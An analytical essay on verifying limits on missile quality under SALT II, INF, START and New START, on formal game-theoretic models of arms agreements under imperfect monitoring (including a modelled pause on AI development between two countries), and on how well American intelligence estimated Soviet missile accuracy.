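SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. An existing missile became a new type if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5 percent, if its number of stages changed, or if it switched from liquid to solid fuel. Changes to guidance did not count, so making the SS-19 more accurate did not violate the treaty.

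The one permitted new missile could change during its early tests. After its 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, the 5 percent rule also applied to it. The negotiators let its measurements vary by up to 10 percent among the last 12 of those launches, but a foreign government still had to measure the missile closely enough to apply the 5 percent rule.

Analysts could estimate a missile's length and diameter from photographs, but estimates of its throw-weight depended partly on telemetry. As the Congressional Research Service points out, SALT II's partial ban on hiding telemetry did not specify which data verification required, so the testing country decided what it could encrypt. The Soviet Union later encrypted much of its telemetry. When American officials objected, the Soviets asked which signals the Americans needed. The Americans would not answer in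 detail, because a list would have revealed what their listening posts could pick up and how they used it. The transparency–security trade-off therefore affected the monitoring state as well as the monitored one.

In 1983 the Soviet Union began flight-testing the SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead. SALT II was not legally in force, but the Soviet and US governments had both said they would respect its limits. The Soviet Union had already named the SS-24 as its one permitted new type, so the SS-25 complied only if it was a version of an older missile. Soviet officials called it a modernised SS-13, a 1960s missile deployed in small numbers. The Reagan administration told Congress that the SS-25 had more than 5 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13 and was therefore a prohibited second new type.

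The case depended on the throw-weight of the SS-13. SALT II's interpretations listed how many warheads each MIRVed missile type had carried in tests but gave no agreed throw-weight for the SS-13, so American analysts had to use their own records of tests from the 1960s, when their sensors were poorer. Soviet officials replied that the American figure was too low.

A small error in the older figure can decide such a case. Suppose analysts know the new missile's throw-weight to within 5 percent and the old one's to within 15 percent. They can be sure of a violation only if their best estimates show an increase of more than about 27 percent, because 1.05 × 1.15 / 0.95 is 1.27. A smaller increase could be measurement error. These margins are invented, but they show how a precise rule can be much stricter as written than in practice.

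The administration also argued that even if the SS-25 was a modified SS-13, it broke another SALT II rule. That rule required the warhead on an existing single-warhead missile with a targeting device to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight, so that its owner could not leave room for more warheads. The Soviet Union rejected both charges and deployed the missile.

The two governments avoided repeating the SS-13 problem in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 by exchanging technical data on their missiles and letting inspectors confirm the data at exhibitions. This gave later measurements an agreed starting point, which had been missing for the SS-13.

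### A factory gate and a cruise missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Under a total ban, inspectors did not need to judge whether one of these missiles had improved, because any such missile was a violation. But the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 at Votkinsk and continued to assemble the permitted SS-25 there. The two missiles each had a stage that looked much the same from outside, and an SS-20 could fit inside an SS-25's sealed canister.

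American inspectors therefore lived outside the factory and checked what left through the gate, and Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant at Magna, Utah. The Americans used an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which imaged only a limited part of the missile through the wall of its canister. The image let them identify an SS-20 by its dimensions without learning the rest of the SS-25's design. The machine reduced the transparency–security trade-off because the inspectors needed to know only whether a missile was an SS-20, and the negotiators could limit the equipment to showing that.

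The arrangement was also fairly cheap. The United States spent $12.4 million a year on monitoring the two sites (Bryan Smith, *Verification After the New START Treaty*, 2020). START I kept the inspectors at Votkinsk to count mobile ICBMs, which had been hard to distinguish by satellite from other cargo leaving the busy plant. The inspectors left in December 2009 as that treaty expired.

Gate monitoring could not detect a missile made at an unmonitored factory. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The missile came from Novator, a design bureau in Yekaterinburg. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of a later treaty, has argued that gate monitoring would not have detected it. Smith replies that gate monitoring is meant to count missiles at declared factories, while national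 technical means are meant to find hidden ones. He is right about the purpose, but his reply also means that finding the 9M729 depended on the older methods.

A cruise missile's range cannot be determined from its appearance, because it depends largely on the engine and the amount of fuel carried, neither of which is visible from outside. Kupperman made the same point about satellite photographs in 1979. SALT II addressed this problem by treating any cruise missile that had flown more than 600 kilometres as capable of that range. The rule was sensible as long as the other side saw the flight and could identify the missile.

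The INF Treaty made this harder by allowing a state to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal on its own. Only someone who knew that both tests had used the same missile could identify the violation, and the American government did not publish the intelligence that persuaded it.

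In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's launch canister and said the missile had a maximum range of 480 kilometres. The United States refused to attend, arguing correctly that a stationary display could not prove the missile's range. But outsiders could not check the American evidence either. NATO governments accepted the accusation, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

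### What telemetry reveals

A foreign analyst who can read a missile's telemetry can work out the missile's mass. An engine's thrust is roughly the mass of fuel it burns each second multiplied by the exhaust speed, and dividing the thrust by the missile's acceleration gives the missile's mass. Suppose the last stage burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second with an exhaust speed of 2,500 metres per second, which produces a thrust of 250,000 newtons. If onboard instruments record an acceleration of 50 metres per second squared just before the engine stops, the remaining mass is 5,000 kilograms. Subtracting 1,500 kilograms for the empty stage leaves a payload of 3,500 kilograms.

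An error of 10 percent in the total mass, or 500 kilograms, becomes an error of 14 percent in the payload, because the analyst subtracts a fixed mass for the empty stage. This is why encryption caused such trouble for SALT II's 5 percent rule. An analyst without the fuel flow or the acceleration has to infer the missing value from radar tracks or the missile's size, with larger errors.

START I removed the discretion over telemetry that SALT II had left to the testing state. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from almost every test of a long-range missile, and could not encrypt it, jam it, send it in a narrow beam or store it in a capsule for recovery. The two sides also exchanged telemetry tapes and the information needed to interpret them. The treaty limited total throw-weight and attributed a number of warheads to each type of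 missile, and both provisions depended on measurements from telemetry.

START I also used throw-weight to prevent the undercounting of warheads, since a state might test a large new missile with only one small warhead and leave space for others. For certain new types, the treaty set a minimum warhead count by dividing 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of its lightest warhead and rounding down. A new missile with a throw-weight of 3,000 kilograms and a single 250-kilogram warhead would count as carrying at least four warheads, because 40 percent of 3,000 is 1,200, and 1,200 divided by 250 is 4.8.

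Most analysts thought the exchange also helped each side better understand the other's missiles, and it may have discouraged worst-case estimates. This benefit is plausible but hard to measure because the Cold War was ending at the same time.

### Why no treaty capped accuracy

None of these agreements set a maximum or minimum CEP, even when both sides could read each other's telemetry. CEP cannot be calculated from one good flight, as throw-weight can, because it describes the pattern of many flights. Observers on foreign ships can record where the warheads fall, but they do not know exactly where the crew aimed. A state that wanted to appear compliant could aim away from the apparent target, or fit the better guidance system only after the tests. Telemetry may help an analyst estimate accuracy, but a treaty would have needed a figure that both governments accepted.

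Both governments wanted more accurate missiles, so verification was probably not the only obstacle. A cap would also have required each to reveal how well its guidance worked, and thus how well it could attack silos.

Some proposals tried to restrict missile accuracy indirectly by limiting the number of flight tests. One was Potter's proposal to stop tests of deployed MIRVed missiles. In March 1977 the Carter administration offered the Soviet Union a broad package that included a limit of six ICBM flight tests a year. Radars and satellites that detect launches could easily have verified this limit. Soviet leaders rejected the package, mainly because it would have cut their largest missiles. SALT II did not limit the number of tests.

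A limit of this kind works by restricting what the owner knows about its own weapon. Each shot gives two measurements of error, one along the line of flight and one across it. If the shots are independent and the pattern is circular, the typical error in a CEP estimated from *n* shots is about 1/(2√*n*). This is 10 percent with 25 shots and about 20 percent with six. Bunn and Tsipis allowed 10 percent for a new American missile. Extra warheads on the same missile add less information than the same number of separate shots, because they share its guidance errors.

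A planner who expected a CEP of 250 metres might then find that the true figure was 300. By the formula used earlier for the SS-19, a warhead's chance of destroying a Minuteman silo would fall from 63 to 50 percent. The main attraction of the idea was that this might make a careful government less willing to attack first but would matter much less for retaliation against cities.

The objections to test limits are also strong. At six tests a year, a state would reach 25 tests in a little over four years, so the limit would delay a new missile more than stop it. Engineers can also test guidance instruments on aircraft and rocket sleds, and improve their maps of the Earth's gravity with satellites, without launching a missile. Civilian space launches can provide some of the same experience as missile tests. A limit would also favour whichever side had finished its tests first.

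A quota on missile tests would deny data to foreign intelligence as well as to the missiles' designers, so each government might become less certain about the accuracy of the other's missiles. Supporters accepted this because they cared more about lowering an attacker's confidence in its missiles than about estimating their accuracy precisely. No two governments have tried such a quota, so the case for it rests on statistics and on what officers have said about how many tests they need.

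### New START and its expiry

New START, signed in April 2010, dropped the limit on throw-weight and the rule that based a missile's warhead count on its tests. It counted the warheads actually mounted on each deployed missile, and inspectors checked a sample. Verifying the main limits therefore no longer required telemetry, as Defense Secretary Robert Gates acknowledged.

Russia had resisted any exchange of telemetry, arguing that an equal obligation would be unfair because it was testing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the compromise had no general ban on encryption and required the sides to exchange data on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year. Russia's objection shows why it is difficult to use telemetry to follow permitted improvements, because the state that is improving its weapons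 reveals the most.

Smith, who had analysed the treaty for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, thought the change was a serious mistake. Under START I, testing a missile with many warheads affected how it was counted. Under New START, Russia could test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one, and add the others in a crisis. He also objected that inspectors could check only ten missiles a year, 2 to 3 percent of the force, and thought they could infer nothing about the rest from those ten.

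The second objection is overstated. If Russia had put more warheads than it declared on one missile in ten, and inspectors had checked ten missiles at random each year, they would have had about a 35 percent chance of missing every violation in the first year and a 4 percent chance over three years. This assumes that crews could not correct the number before the inspectors arrived. The first is stronger, because keeping spare warheads ready to load broke no rule and inspections could not prevent it.

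Most of the monitoring under New START ended before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the United States began withholding its own telemetry that June. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not include inspections or telemetry.

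When New START expired, the United States and Russia lost their legal right under it to inspections, data and telemetry. The treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's national technical means, and on hiding forces from them, also ended. A 1988 agreement on advance notice of missile launches does not depend on New START, but the notices contain no information about a missile's quality. The Congressional Research Service said in 2011 that the records from START I would stay useful for as long as the two countries kept the missiles they described. American analysts have far less shared data for checking their estimates of missiles that Russia has introduced since then.

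## Formal models of agreements under imperfect monitoring

The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile silos without inspectors, admitted inspectors to verify the ban on intermediate-range missiles, and never limited accuracy. Political scientists and economists have built formal models to explain why rivals can agree on some limits and not others. They assume that each state does what serves it best, and work out when both states would rather keep an agreement than break it.

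### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman, who credited satellites with making SALT I possible, based their explanation on a model in which two states dispute a valuable good. One state may arm, and the other monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as war or an arms build-up of its own, or offers the arming state a share of the disputed good. If the arming state accepts, it decides whether to invest in weapons, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the investment succeeds, both states learn of it at once, and the newly armed state can demand a larger share. If it fails, the monitoring state still detects the attempt with probability τ, using only its own satellites and spies.

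Without a deal, the arming state invests whenever it can. The monitoring state either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race, and both outcomes waste resources. *S* is the amount the two states would save by making a deal, so it is also the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for restraint. An arming state that is caught loses the reward. The two states can make a deal without inspections if

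δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*

*G* is what the arming state gains from a successful investment, compared with what it would have after being caught and punished. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. The right side, the temptation to cheat, is the expected gain minus the cost. The left side is the expected loss. A cheating state loses its reward if the investment succeeds, because success exposes the cheating, or if the investment fails and the monitoring state detects it.

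Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, *k* = 0.1 and *S* = 1. If *G* is 5, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.8. The expected loss is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so τ must be at least 0.62/0.72, or about 86 percent. If *G* is 5.5, τ must be at least about 99 percent. If *G* is 5.7, the temptation exceeds the expected loss even when detection is certain.

These values fit the model only if the two states would fight or race without a deal. The disputed good is worth one unit per period, or 10 in total after discounting. If conflict would leave the monitoring state with 5 and the arming state with 4, then it destroys 1, which is *S*, and a newly armed state could expect between 9 and 9.7. If the monitoring state would tolerate arming instead, the formulas in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman give an *S* of only about 0.36, and *G* could not exceed about 3.9.

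The case where *G* is 5.7 conflicts with another of Coe and Vaynman's assumptions, that periods are short enough to make *k* and λ small. They conclude that perfect monitoring always makes a deal possible if it reveals no other secrets. In the example, however, the arming state has a one-in-five chance of success before anyone can respond, so even perfect monitoring can detect arming too late. The table below shows what happens if the monitoring state can respond ten times as often, with the cost, the discounting and the chance of success scaled to the shorter period.

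| Gain from arming (*G*) | Detection needed per period | Detection needed per period, if periods are a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 86% | 8% |
| 5.5 | 99% | 9% |
| 5.7 | impossible | 10% |

A 10 percent chance of detection in each of ten short periods gives only about a 65 percent chance overall, but it deters cheating that certain detection at the end of one long period would not deter. The speed of detection and response can therefore matter more than the chance of eventually finding a violation.

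The example also shows how a permitted improvement can undermine a limit on something else. Suppose a treaty caps launchers, and better guidance makes each hidden launcher more useful, so that *G* rises from 5 to 5.5. The monitoring state must then detect 99 percent of violations instead of 86 percent, although the treaty and the satellites have not changed. If it cannot observe the improvement in guidance, it does not know that its satellites are no longer good enough.

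### Why inspections can fail too

If satellites and spies detect too little, the arming state can admit inspectors and raise τ. But inspectors may also learn military secrets, which creates a transparency–security trade-off. In the model, the deal must give the monitoring state at least what it could get by attacking with this information, and the arming state at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If these two amounts add up to more than the total value in dispute, no division satisfies both states.

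In the example with *G* at 5, suppose the inspectors' information raises the value of conflict for the monitoring state from 5 to 5.1 and lowers it for the arming state from 4 to 3.9. A deal is still possible, but the required detection rate rises to 89 percent. If the information is worth 0.2 instead of 0.1, the two states cannot make a deal at any detection rate. Faster responses also make a deal easier to sustain in this case. With periods a tenth as long, the deal could hold even if the information were worth almost 0.9, because the arming state would gain less by expelling the inspectors.

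Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off depends on what other secrets are near the thing being inspected. Plants that produce nuclear material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit them all. They use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Information from inspecting those bases would also have helped the United States choose targets for an attack.

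Negotiators can sometimes make the trade-off milder. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections of their own facilities, and in the second round they proposed access to a single production site, with the kind of sensor that inspectors later used at Votkinsk. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their armed forces opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The case fits the theory, but it is hard to say how much the milder trade-off contributed, because Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the two rounds and wanted agreements more than his predecessors had.

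In the model, without a deal, the arming state stays closed to inspectors even though everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of a hidden programme, a point that American officials largely missed in Iraq.

### Technologies with civilian uses

A treaty is harder to verify when the weapon it limits resembles something civilian. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two properties of a technology affect verification. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more about matters outside the treaty when the technology is widely used.

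Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other military activity, so most states have accepted inspectors. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not mention any wider military danger. Warships have many civilian counterparts but are easy to tell apart from them, so governments could limit warships without inspectors.

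Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". They classified 24 weapons technologies and counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time. Five cases were in the dead zone, including drones, cyber weapons and space technology since 1970. Governments agreed to ban only one of the five, biological weapons, and the convention banning them had serious verification problems.

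The talks on anti-satellite weapons are an example of the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1978 and 1979 Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in a ban, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military systems.

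The theory explains this history well, but Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and some of their comparisons have other possible explanations. For example, they attribute the success of SALT I partly to changes in rockets, because the Soviet Union had moved its ICBMs into silos while its space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Satellites improved in the same years, so this explanation and Coe and Vaynman's both fit the case.

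Their study also barely addresses weapon quality. It covers whole weapons and excludes components and technologies that improve their performance, such as microprocessors and stealth, so it would not count a guidance system as a case. By their criteria, ICBMs since 1970 are among the easiest weapons to limit. This is true of launchers but not of accuracy, because an observer who can tell an ICBM from a space rocket still does not know its CEP.

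Vaynman and Volpe predict that states will fail to limit military AI, because military and civilian systems will look alike and will be used almost everywhere. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although a state could then respond only after the harm was done. Their prediction extends the theory beyond its evidence, since AI mostly serves to improve other weapons, and they left such technologies out of the 29 cases. The prediction also concerns limits on AI's uses, and a limit on computing hardware might be easier to check.

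### When each side misreads the other

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their main results, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain because a state that complied could still lose its reward.

Other theorists treat such mistakes as the central problem. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, study how rivals bargain through their actions, for example by holding back a weapon in the hope that the other side will do the same. They consider this tacit bargaining especially important for maintaining treaties. It requires each side to read the other's behaviour correctly. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (2011), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, examine several reasons why a side may fail to do so. A rival may misrepresent its actions,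 intelligence may be poor, an observer may misinterpret good information, and a government may not fully control its own forces.

Even a small error rate can undermine mutual restraint. Suppose two states each copy what they believe the other did last year, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of mistaking restraint for a build-up. The chance of ten years without a false alarm is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. After a false alarm, one state builds, the other builds in reply, and a further mistake can leave both building at once. If neither ever mistakes a build-up for restraint, both will then keep building indefinitely.

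A state can reduce false alarms by ignoring small apparent violations, but it will then miss some real ones. Suppose its estimates of a rival's missile performance have a standard error of 10 percent, and it responds only when the estimate is more than 20 percent above the limit. It will wrongly accuse a rival exactly at the limit about 2 percent of the time, and it will miss a real excess of 10 percent about 84 percent of the time. SALT II's 5 percent rule on throw-weight had this tradeoff.

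Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish misperception (imperfect observation of an adversary's actions) from mistrust (uncertainty about its preferences or capabilities). In a repeated version of their model, states can gradually learn about each other but can also fall into spirals and cycles of conflict. The distinction matters when weapon quality is hidden, because an analyst may observe every flight test correctly and still not know how accurate the missile is.

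Coe and Vaynman criticise Downs and Rocke, among others, for treating imperfect monitoring as a given, even though a state can choose to let inspectors in. This criticism is fair for launchers and factories, but weaker for a quality such as missile accuracy (CEP), which even the missile's owner knows only approximately. An inspector with full access would still have to work with an estimate.

### An AI pause that weakens with age

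Coe and Vaynman hold λ and *G* constant, but both can change while an agreement is in force. In the example with *G* at 5, raising λ from 0.20 to 0.23 makes a deal impossible at any detection rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an AI agreement that weakens for a similar reason. The paper is a November 2026 preprint whose sole author, Li Gan, is an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan used Anthropic's AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and then checked its output.

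Two countries agree that for 36 months they will not make their most advanced AI systems more capable. One is six months ahead of the other. Both may continue safety research and add chips and data centres, and their computing power doubles every six months. A country that secretly resumes development late in the pause therefore has more computing power than one that resumes early, and needs less time to catch up.

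Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research. The follower also advances by absorbing the leader's methods, but this slows as the gap closes. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. After one year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' systems stays the same throughout, so a government that watched only this gap would not notice that it had less time to respond.

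The next step is to find how much monitoring would deter cheating. In Gan's main example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival does not answer in time. Monitoring finds a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the rival has *w* months in which a response would still help. The cheating country escapes detection for that long with probability *e*^(−*mw*). It prefers to comply if

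2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*)

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating, so *m* cannot exceed about 0.0556. The response time *w* must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and from then on neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

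The table below shows how the date changes when Gan varies one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The rival needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a lead worth 12 months of initial progress is decisive | 12.4 |
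| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and absorbs none of its methods | never |

The example stops applying at 31.8 months, because the pause would then end before a secret advance could succeed. The date for matched safety research assumes that this research cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent.

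These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on illustrative inputs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also illustrative. When Gan uses the risks of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project scenario, which are much higher than those in the main example, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting development would be so dangerous that a country would rather let its rival cheat, so the threat to restart is not credible.

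The model also assumes that a follower wins once it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's calibration, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, even if it waited the full 36 months. The result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for military advantage.

The conclusion that response time shrinks is much better supported than the dates, because it follows whenever research capacity grows while the systems stay frozen. In the model, an agreement that also froze computing power would stop this decline. But better research methods could shorten response time just as more chips would, and they would be harder to observe.

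Deterrence in this model also leaves a large risk. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable on average would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time, so a government that cheated anyway would probably succeed. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Gan also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

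### Politics, advantage and gradual improvement

Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block arms control agreements mainly because each government refuses the inspections that would reassure hawks on the other side, whereas many earlier scholars saw domestic politics as the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is plausible for treaties that failed over inspections, but domestic politics can also determine what a government wants to limit.

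Before the ABM Treaty, for example, Pentagon leaders came to support strict limits on missile defenses even though monitoring had not improved. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build defensive missiles at twelve American sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the full system, and they began to support strict limits on both countries. Coe and Vaynman's model could represent this as a fall in what the United States expected to get without a deal, but it does not explain why that expectation changed.

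The same history supports the objection that states use arms control to gain an advantage. Some American officials preferred a complete ban on missile defences, partly because it would have been easier to verify. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing, because they expected American technology to be superior in the long run.

Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it through a deal that reflects the likely result of a race, because the deal costs less than racing. But this requires both sides to expect roughly the same result. Suppose the disputed goods are worth 10, and one state expects to get 6 from a race while the other expects 5. These add up to 11, so no division gives both states what they expect, and better monitoring of compliance does not help. The model avoids this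 problem by assuming that both states know all the relevant values. Such disagreements are more likely when weapon quality is hidden, because each government knows more about its own research than about its rival's.

The model also treats arming as a single choice that either succeeds or fails. Coe and Vaynman expect similar results if states can choose how much to arm. This is reasonable for the number of missiles, but gradual improvements in quality differ in two ways. First, in the model, everyone learns immediately when arming succeeds, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. A state that has improved its missiles' guidance may prefer to keep that secret, in which case success would not expose the violation. Second, the model assumes that the monitoring state will end the deal over any violation it detects, but a government might not give up a whole treaty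 because its rival's missiles have become 5 percent more accurate. A rival that expects this can improve its missiles in small steps.

These models help identify the conditions an agreement depends on, and some of their results are not obvious, such as the importance of responding quickly. They cannot supply the values of τ and *G* for a real treaty. *G* depends on how good the rival's weapons would be, which is often what the monitoring state is trying to find out. τ is difficult to measure because undetected violations do not appear in the record. A government that has found no cheating cannot tell from this alone whether its monitoring has deterred the other side or missed its violations.

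## Intelligence estimates compared with what was later learned

Governments rarely learn how wrong they were about a rival's weapons, because the rival keeps its records secret. Soviet missile accuracy is an exception. American analysts estimated it repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2008 Podvig published figures from the Soviet side. The SALT agreements did not restrict accuracy, so comparing the estimates with these figures shows how well one state could track another's permitted improvements.

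The American figures come mostly from National Intelligence Estimates, secret assessments that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other US agencies prepared together. An agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote.

### Inferring accuracy from flight tests

Analysts worked out a Soviet missile's CEP from telemetry, radar tracks and the places where test warheads fell.

The telemetry arrived without labels, so an analyst first had to work out which measurement each signal carried. The CIA's *Telemetry Analysis* explains how engine shutdown helped identify them. In one type of liquid-fuelled engine, pressure in the fuel system drops to zero in well under a second, but the heavy turbine that drives the pumps takes four to eight seconds to stop. A signal that fades over several seconds after shutdown is therefore probably the turbine's speed.

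Guidance signals are harder to interpret. A missile's accelerometers measure changes in its speed, and its computer uses the readings to time the release of each warhead. An analyst who can identify these readings can compare the path the missile's instruments recorded with the path radar observed. But the difference includes the radar's error as well as the missile's, so if the radar is less precise, the comparison reveals little about the missile.

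The points of impact are also hard to interpret without the aim point. If analysts assume that the crew aimed at the centre of a cluster of impacts, they will miss any error that pushed every warhead the same way. For example, if half the warheads land within 250 metres of the centre, and the centre is 200 metres from the real aim point, then half land within about 305 metres of the aim point. MIRVs make this harder because each warhead has its own aim point.

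An analyst can also estimate the total error from its separate causes. In an invented example, the guidance instruments contribute 300 metres, imperfect knowledge of gravity 150 metres and re-entry 200 metres. If these errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 390 metres. If the analyst assumes that the instruments are twice as good, the total falls to about 290 metres. Two analysts could therefore study the same flights and reach estimates about 100 metres apart.

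American analysts could calibrate such a method by testing it on American missiles, whose aim points and instruments they knew. This helped with Soviet missiles only if Soviet instruments had similar kinds of errors, which was one of the things the analysts were trying to find out.

Plentiful data did not guarantee a good estimate. The Soviet SS-6, an early ICBM, flew often because it also launched spacecraft, and American listening posts recorded its telemetry from before lift-off until impact. But the CIA's *The Case of the SS-6* calls the assessment "disappointingly wide of the mark". The CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* reports that American agencies broadly agreed about Soviet missiles in 1959 but were arguing by 1964, mainly because they had more information to interpret. Analysts today may have less data, since most countries apparently encrypt their telemetry, according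 to the National Security Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020).

### Team B and the 1977 tests

When the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, American agencies agreed that the missiles carrying them, early versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, had a CEP of about 470 metres at best. They thought the next generation might reach 280 metres but did not expect it until the early 1980s.

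Some of President Gerald Ford's outside advisers on intelligence thought the agencies were underestimating Soviet progress. In August 1975 they asked him to let independent experts analyse the same secret data. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put them off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The experts, who became known as Team B, worked in three panels that studied missile accuracy, air defences and Soviet objectives respectively.

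The third panel, which became famous, accused the agencies of underestimating a Soviet drive for superiority in its report, Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) criticised the choice of members from only one side of the debate, which predetermined the outcome. The committee thought better of the two technical panels, which had exchanged views with the government's analysts and contributed constructively. It did not try to judge whose estimates were right.

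After 1976 the National Intelligence Estimates generally gave the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs a CEP of about 400 metres instead of 470. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of all three missiles, years before American analysts had expected them. The agencies put the CEP of these versions at between 220 and 280 metres. Even Bunn and Tsipis, who doubted that a Soviet first strike could succeed, used 250 metres for the SS-19 in 1983, which is within this range.

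It is unclear how much of this change was due to Team B. Podvig attributes the move to 400 metres to the panel's challenge. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, denies that the panel's arguments had much effect and says the flight tests of 1977 and 1978 changed the estimates. Garthoff had served in US intelligence and on the SALT delegation, and had long criticised alarming views of Soviet intentions. He is probably right about the larger change, to between 220 and 280 metres, because it concerned missiles that had not flown when Team B met, but the panel may have caused the smaller change to 400 metres.

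### What the Soviet records show

Podvig took the Soviet accuracy figures, like his missile counts, from Kataev's papers. The papers give the first SS-17 and SS-18 a CEP of 700 metres and the first SS-19 a CEP of 650 metres. For the improved versions, the figures are between 350 and 430 metres. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop ICBMs with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and it deployed them in the late 1980s.

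The American estimates were therefore too low for both generations, so they overstated the missiles' accuracy. The original figure of 470 metres was already too low, and the revision after 1976 increased the error. The technical panels may have deserved the Senate committee's praise for how they worked, but their exchange of views did not make the estimate more accurate.

American analysts estimated the change in accuracy between the generations much better than the level of accuracy. If the new CEP was 250 metres, their estimates imply a fall of 38 to 47 percent, depending on whether the old CEP was 400 or 470 metres. The middle of the Soviet ranges implies a fall of about 42 percent. One mistaken assumption carried over from the first estimate to the second would produce this pattern, though two generations of missiles are too few to prove that this happened. The analysts clearly detected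 the improvement, as Milburn and Watman had predicted they could. The Soviet engineers had made most of the changes in the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads, and had left the missile frames almost untouched.

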